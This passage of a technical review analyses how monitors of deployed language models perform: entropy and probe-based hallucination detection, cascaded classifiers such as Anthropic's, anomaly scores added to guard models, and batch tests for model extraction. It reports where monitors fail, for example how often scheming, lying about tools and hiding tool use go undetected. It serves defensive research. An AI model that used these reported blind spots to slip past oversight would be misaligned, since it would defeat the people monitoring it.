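This limits what any threshold can do. Suppose 30% of wrong answers have an entropy of exactly zero. A threshold of zero or more catches at most 70% of the errors, and a threshold low enough to catch the rest would flag every answer. A probe trained to predict entropy has the same weakness, because even a perfect prediction would give these errors a low score.

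A model can be confidently wrong because it never learned the answer, or despite having learned it. To study the second kind of error, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, took questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then asked them again in ways that led to mistakes. They report that high-certainty errors of this kind occurred in 9% to 43% of cases. Because they chose prompts that bring out such errors, this range does not estimate how many errors an entropy alarm would miss in ordinary traffic.

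Simhi and colleagues also found that existing methods for reducing hallucinations could do well on average but fail disproportionately on these confident errors. A probe trained specifically on those errors did 1% to 5% better than the general methods, which suggests that the activations contain some sign of the error even when the output does not.

### Joining entropy with a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues trained such a probe on correct and wrong answers. Among Qwen3-4B answers with zero entropy, the probe often gave wrong answers higher risk scores than correct ones. They then fitted a second logistic regression to combine the probe's output with an entropy score, and tested it on four models and three datasets.

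Adding semantic entropy to the probe raised the probe's AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 to 0.06. Adding the probe to semantic entropy was less reliable and raised the AUROC in only 5 of the 12:

| Model | TriviaQA: entropy / combined | BioASQ: entropy / combined | MedicalQA: entropy / combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.666 |
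| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.628 |

The probe helped most on Qwen, where confident errors were a clear problem, and hurt on Llama and Ministral. Each test set had only 150 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The case for adding the probe is stronger when the operator has the compute for only one answer per question. Pairing it with that answer's average negative log-probability, a score that takes very little compute, raised AUROC above that of the score alone in 10 of the 12 combinations.

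**A different kind of threshold.** Phillips and colleagues set their thresholds to limit the share of wrong answers among those the system lets through, instead of the FPR. If $\pi$ is the share of all answers that are wrong, the share among those let through is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\text{TPR})}{\pi(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})}$$

The share of wrong answers among those let through is closer to what users care about, but it depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%. If the model gets 20% of questions wrong, 10% of the answers let through will be wrong. If the questions become harder and the model gets half of them wrong, that share rises to 31%, even with the same TPR and FPR.

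Each threshold was chosen on 150 calibration questions, for target error rates between 5% and 30%, and the error rate was then measured on the test questions. On TriviaQA, the error rate missed the target by an average of 4 to 22 percentage points with semantic entropy alone, depending on the model, and by 3 to 8 points with the combined score. On BioASQ, the average miss was 7 to 20 points with semantic entropy alone and 6 to 39 points with the combined score.

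In one favourable example, Ministral on BioASQ, the combined scores could bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly all the answers, something entropy scores could not do.

### Small losses and weak scores

A label-free score's AUROC drops little on new subjects partly because it is low to begin with. Perplexity on Qwen3-8B had an average AUROC of 0.65 across OpenHalDet's 17 datasets, about the same as the calibrated entropy score's median. The next table compares a score whose AUROC stays at 0.65 with the average hallucination-neuron probe, assuming that 30% of answers are wrong, the FPR is 5% and scores follow bell curves of equal spread.

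| Detector | AUROC | Wrong answers caught | Wrong among answers without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 30% |
| Entropy score, any subject | 0.65 | 14% | 28% |
| Trained probe, familiar subject | 0.783 | 30% | 24% |
| Trained probe, new subject | 0.563 | 8% | 29% |

On a new subject, the probe loses most of its value and the entropy score loses none, but the entropy score still leaves only about one percentage point fewer errors. A higher FPR is often reasonable when errors are this common. If the threshold were set to flag 20% of correct answers (an FPR of 20%), the entropy score would catch 38% of wrong answers and reduce the remaining error rate to 25%.

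Even entropy scores are only partly stable. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity averages 0.65 but ranges from 0.51 on one set of programming problems to 0.79 on a test of calling software tools. An operator who measured it only on tool calls would greatly overestimate how well it works on code.

A stable AUROC would not guarantee a stable threshold either, because the scores of correct and wrong answers can rise or fall together. OpenHalDet and the studies of entropy probes, hallucination neurons, learned input vectors and SpikeScore report only AUROCs, which would not reveal such a shift. Phillips and colleagues set thresholds in advance but tested them on questions from the same dataset. Cherif applied thresholds from one dataset to another, but the results mostly reflected how often the models were wrong.

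An operator with a few hundred checked answers from each subject can run the missing test. They would set thresholds for an entropy score and a correctness probe on one subject, then compare the two methods' FPR and TPR on another.

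## Adding a few labels, a second monitor or a batch test

Moving a threshold only trades false alarms against missed cases. If no threshold gives an acceptable balance, the operator needs more information than a single score per request. That information can come from a few confirmed incidents, a second monitor or a comparison of many requests at once.

### A handful of confirmed incidents

A Mahalanobis distance rises whichever way a request departs from benign traffic. A confirmed incident tells the operator which direction to watch. If $b$ is the incident's activation vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of benign activations, a simple probe scores a request $x$ by

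$$s(x) = w^\top(x-\mu), \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(b-\mu)$$

Everything here except $b$ comes from benign examples. Suppose benign activations have two dimensions with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, and the incident is at (2, 1). Along the line from the mean to the incident, the incident is 1.7 benign standard deviations from the mean. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the probe away from the direction in which benign activations vary most, which increases the distance to 2.7 standard deviations. If similar cases vary around the incident as benign examples vary around their mean, the detection rate at a 1% FPR rises from 27% to 65%.

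Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether extra benign examples help in practice. They trained probes on a few spam emails and either 1,750 legitimate emails or an equal number of legitimate and spam emails. In a second task, the bad examples were dishonest answers that a model gave under pressure despite knowing the truth, and the larger benign set had 340 answers. The table shows how much the larger benign set changed the AUROC and the detection rate at a 1% FPR, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC.

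| Test | 1–10 bad examples | 50–150 bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 / +9.3 points | 0.000 / +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 / +3.4 points | +0.007 / +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 / −3.1 points | −0.011 / −5.9 points |

The extra benign examples helped on familiar kinds of data and slightly reduced detection on an unfamiliar one. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the set this way raised detection by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Expanding the set ten or twenty times made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples.

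These gains come from comparing two ways of training a probe, and the study includes no label-free detector. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model. The results make it reasonable to try training a probe on very few incidents, far fewer than the thousands of harmful examples Chen and colleagues used for their per-cluster correction. But they don't show that the probe will beat a distance score.

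With three incidents, the operator can train the probe three times, leaving out a different incident each time, and test whether it flags the missing one within the false-alarm budget. Even if it catches all three, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. With two incidents, it could be as low as 22% even if the probe catches both, and with only one, there is nothing left to test on. Incidents from the same user or attack script aren't independent, so three of them provide closer to one incident's worth of evidence.

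Using a probe is justified when the incidents share a cause that is likely to recur, the probe catches incidents held out of its training, and the label-free detector misses them. Even then, the operator should keep the label-free detector for other kinds of harm and split the false-positive budget between the two. By the union bound, two alarms with false-positive rates of 0.5% each have a combined rate of at most 1%. At an AUROC of 0.90, halving the budget can lower the label-free detector's true-positive rate from 30% to 22%, so the probe has to catch enough to make up for that loss. With only one incident, it is safer to run the probe without alarms and read the requests it scores highest, which may reveal a second and third incident.

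### Sending suspicious requests to a second check

In a cascade, a cheap score screens all the traffic and escalates suspicious requests to a more expensive monitor, which decides whether to raise an alarm. A benign request causes a false alarm only if both stages flag it. Let $f_1$ and $t_1$ be the first stage's FPR and TPR, and let $f_{2|1}$ and $t_{2|1}$ be the second stage's rates on the requests it receives. Then

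$$\text{FPR} = f_1 \times f_{2|1}, \qquad \text{TPR} = t_1 \times t_{2|1}$$

If the two stages make independent errors, the second stage's rates on escalated requests are the same as its ordinary rates, $f_2$ and $t_2$. Without independence, the combined FPR can be anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\, f_1+f_2-1) \;\le\; \text{FPR} \;\le\; \min(f_1, f_2)$$

and the same bounds hold for the TPR. Here is an invented example:

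| | First stage | Second stage on all traffic | Cascade, independent errors | Cascade, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0% to 1% |
| TPR | 80% | 90% | 72% | 70% to 80% |

In the service with 100 bad requests in a million, if the two monitors' scores were independent, there would be about 500 false alarms a day and 72 correct ones. In the worst case, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, as many as if the second stage checked every request, and the cascade would save only computation. The actual number is probably in between, because a harmless question about malware can score high on both monitors. If the second stage flagged 10% of the benign requests it received, there would be about 5,000 false alarms.

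The operator should therefore measure the combined rate directly. Certifying a budget of 0.045% still takes at least 6,656 benign requests, but someone has to read only the 333 or so that reach the second stage.

A cascade can't catch bad requests that its first stage misses, so the first stage's threshold should be loose. If benign and bad requests have normally distributed scores with equal variance, escalating 95% of the bad requests means also escalating 43% of benign traffic at an AUROC of 0.90, but only 5% at 0.99. Many of the label-free scores in published tests are too weak to save much work in a cascade that must catch nearly all bad requests.

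### Cascades in use

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the cascade that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange is

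$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

so a strong probe score can still lead to a refusal when the classifier's score is low.

Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one exchange for every 110 escalated.

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but defines it as a share of all queries. The difference is small if harmful queries are rare. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, 100 of the 500 refusals per million queries would be correct, and the FPR would be 0.04%.

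Anthropic also calls the result an 87% drop from the original system, which refused 0.38%. In the paper's own comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and a cascade without a probe refused only 0.036%. The probe's main advantage was that it saved computing power. The cascade without it used 27.8% as much as the previous generation, and the version with it used 3.5%. That version also held up well against deliberate attack, with one high-risk vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts.

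On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less closely with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores improved detection. The false-alarm calculation requires their errors on benign requests to be independent, and the lower correlation on jailbreak attempts is not evidence that they are.

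*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind independently arrived at a similar design. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds. Requests with probe scores below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one raise an alarm immediately, and a language model checks only those in between. The combined FPR can't fall below the rate of false immediate alarms, however good the language model is. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

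Both companies' probes learned from labelled examples, so their results are evidence for cascades and not for label-free first stages.

### Adding anomaly scores to a guard model

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether label-free scores help a trained monitor detect unfamiliar misbehaviour. The training set of their benchmark, MOOD, deliberately leaves out seven kinds of failure. They trained a guard model on this set and added two anomaly scores: the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those on safe conversations, and perplexity under a language model trained on safe conversations.

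They combined the scores in a weighted sum:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{anomaly}}(x)$$

They normalised and averaged the two anomaly scores for the version that uses both. They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not lower detection of familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% FPR, which requires labelled examples of familiar harms but none of the seven new ones. A high anomaly score can raise an alarm even when the guard model's score is fairly low, whereas a cascade raises one only if both stages flag the conversation.

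The table gives detection rates for the version built on Gemma 2 9B, with each threshold set to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
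| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues' main result, a rise in detection from 39% to 45%, includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unfamiliar failures alone, detection rose from 31% to 39%. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks and scheming, and three kinds of failure still went almost undetected. Perplexity did little to detect the lies about tools because averaging over all the tokens diluted the effect of the few unusual words.

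Adding more monitors of the same kind did not help. An ensemble of five guard models averaged 37.1% across the eight sets, slightly less than a single guard model did, because the five models' scores were highly correlated.

The 1% FPR applies only to familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added and 97.8% with both. If 2% of a service's benign traffic were in Swahili, the version with only the Mahalanobis distance added would have an overall FPR of about 2.9%.

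Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut the 98.4% to 7.6% and left average detection at 44.8%. Labels for benign requests can be as valuable as labels for incidents, and they are much easier to get because each reviewed false alarm supplies one. But the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to check whether the fix would also make the detector miss them.

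### Testing a whole batch

Many deviations that are too small to flag individually can be easy to detect together. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 100 requests in a batch of 1,000 come from a coordinated attack that raises their scores by 1 on average. A threshold with a 1% FPR catches about 9 of the 100 attack requests and also flags about 9 benign ones.

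The batch's mean score rises by 0.1. The mean of 1,000 independent benign requests has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000 = 0.032, so a batch alarm with a 1% FPR needs a threshold of 0.074. The attack would push the mean above that threshold about 79% of the time.

If a share $\rho$ of a batch of $m$ requests scores $d$ standard deviations higher, the batch's mean score rises by about $\rho d\sqrt{m}$ of its own standard deviations. The batch must therefore be four times as large to produce the same shift when the share of bad requests halves. In the service with 100 bad requests in a million, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would need a batch of about 165 million requests for a 50% chance of detection at a 1% FPR. Batch tests suit concentrated attacks, such as many requests from one account, but not rare, scattered ones.

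The calculation also assumes that the benign scores in a batch are independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.01, the mean's standard deviation would be 0.105 instead of 0.032, and 24% of benign batches would raise an alarm.

**Comparing distributions.** A test on the mean misses changes that don't affect the mean, such as a wider spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can detect these changes because it measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied it to safety classifiers' scores and detected 86.8% of artificial shifts. With a window of 100 requests, the alarm came an average of about 40 requests after the shift. Most of the shifts were drastic, replacing benign prompts with harmful ones. On varied production traffic, false alarms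 were 5.4 times as common unless the thresholds came from similar traffic.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors instead of single scores. It uses a function $k$ that is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for very different ones. For an incoming batch $X$ and a benign batch $Y$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where each bar denotes an average over pairs. If the average similarity is 0.3 within the incoming batch, 0.2 within the benign one and 0.2 between them, the result is 0.1. For two batches of the same kind it is close to zero.

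*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) used MMD to detect people who query a model in bulk to train a copy of it. The vectors came from a separate text encoder, not from the model's activations. With batches of 1,500 queries, the test flagged 0.3% of benign batches. It caught 59% of attack batches when 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% when 10% did, and all of them when 25% did.

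In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested MMD on weekly traffic from real chat logs with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, but it flagged 11.6% of normal weeks. Ordinary users also act together, for example when students work on the same homework, so their queries are not independent. Thresholds therefore have to come from whole past weeks, which are scarce. Khilar notes that having no false alarms in 960 batches from 24 weeks shows only that the rate is below about 12%, because the 24 weeks are the independent units. Certifying a rate of 1% would take 299 weeks, or nearly six years.

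A batch test can also use activations. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) describes a test that compares a model's hidden states with an attack-free reference batch, so it needs no examples of attacks. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also returns the activation features that differ most between the two batches.

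### Finding the requests behind a batch alarm

A batch alarm means the batch as a whole is unusual. It doesn't identify which request caused the alarm, and often no single request did. In the example with 1,000 requests, reading the 100 with the highest scores would find only about 33 of the 100 attacks. An operator can use the alarm to start an investigation, but blocking the whole batch would also block 900 harmless requests.

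Some methods use the batch to improve the scores of individual cases. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods that used a whole batch of test data did better than those that scored each case alone. The tests used quirky Mistral models, in which certain names trigger an unreliable way of answering. The best single-case method, a Mahalanobis distance, had an average AUROC of 0.87, and the best batch method, quantum entropy, reached 0.94.

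Quantum entropy rescales the batch so that benign activations would vary equally in all directions. It then finds the direction in which the batch varies most and gives extra weight to each case's position along that direction. This works well when many anomalies share a cause, as they did here, because they all increase the batch's variance in the same direction. EleutherAI cautions that the advantage may disappear if every anomaly is of a new type. These results are AUROCs, with no threshold set in advance.

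Khilar's main detector likewise picks out a group of accounts for review. When it raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts in the group belonged to the attacker, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts. When several harmless accounts worked through a standard set of mathematics questions, as a customer might when evaluating a model, the detector raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for real attempts to copy the model.
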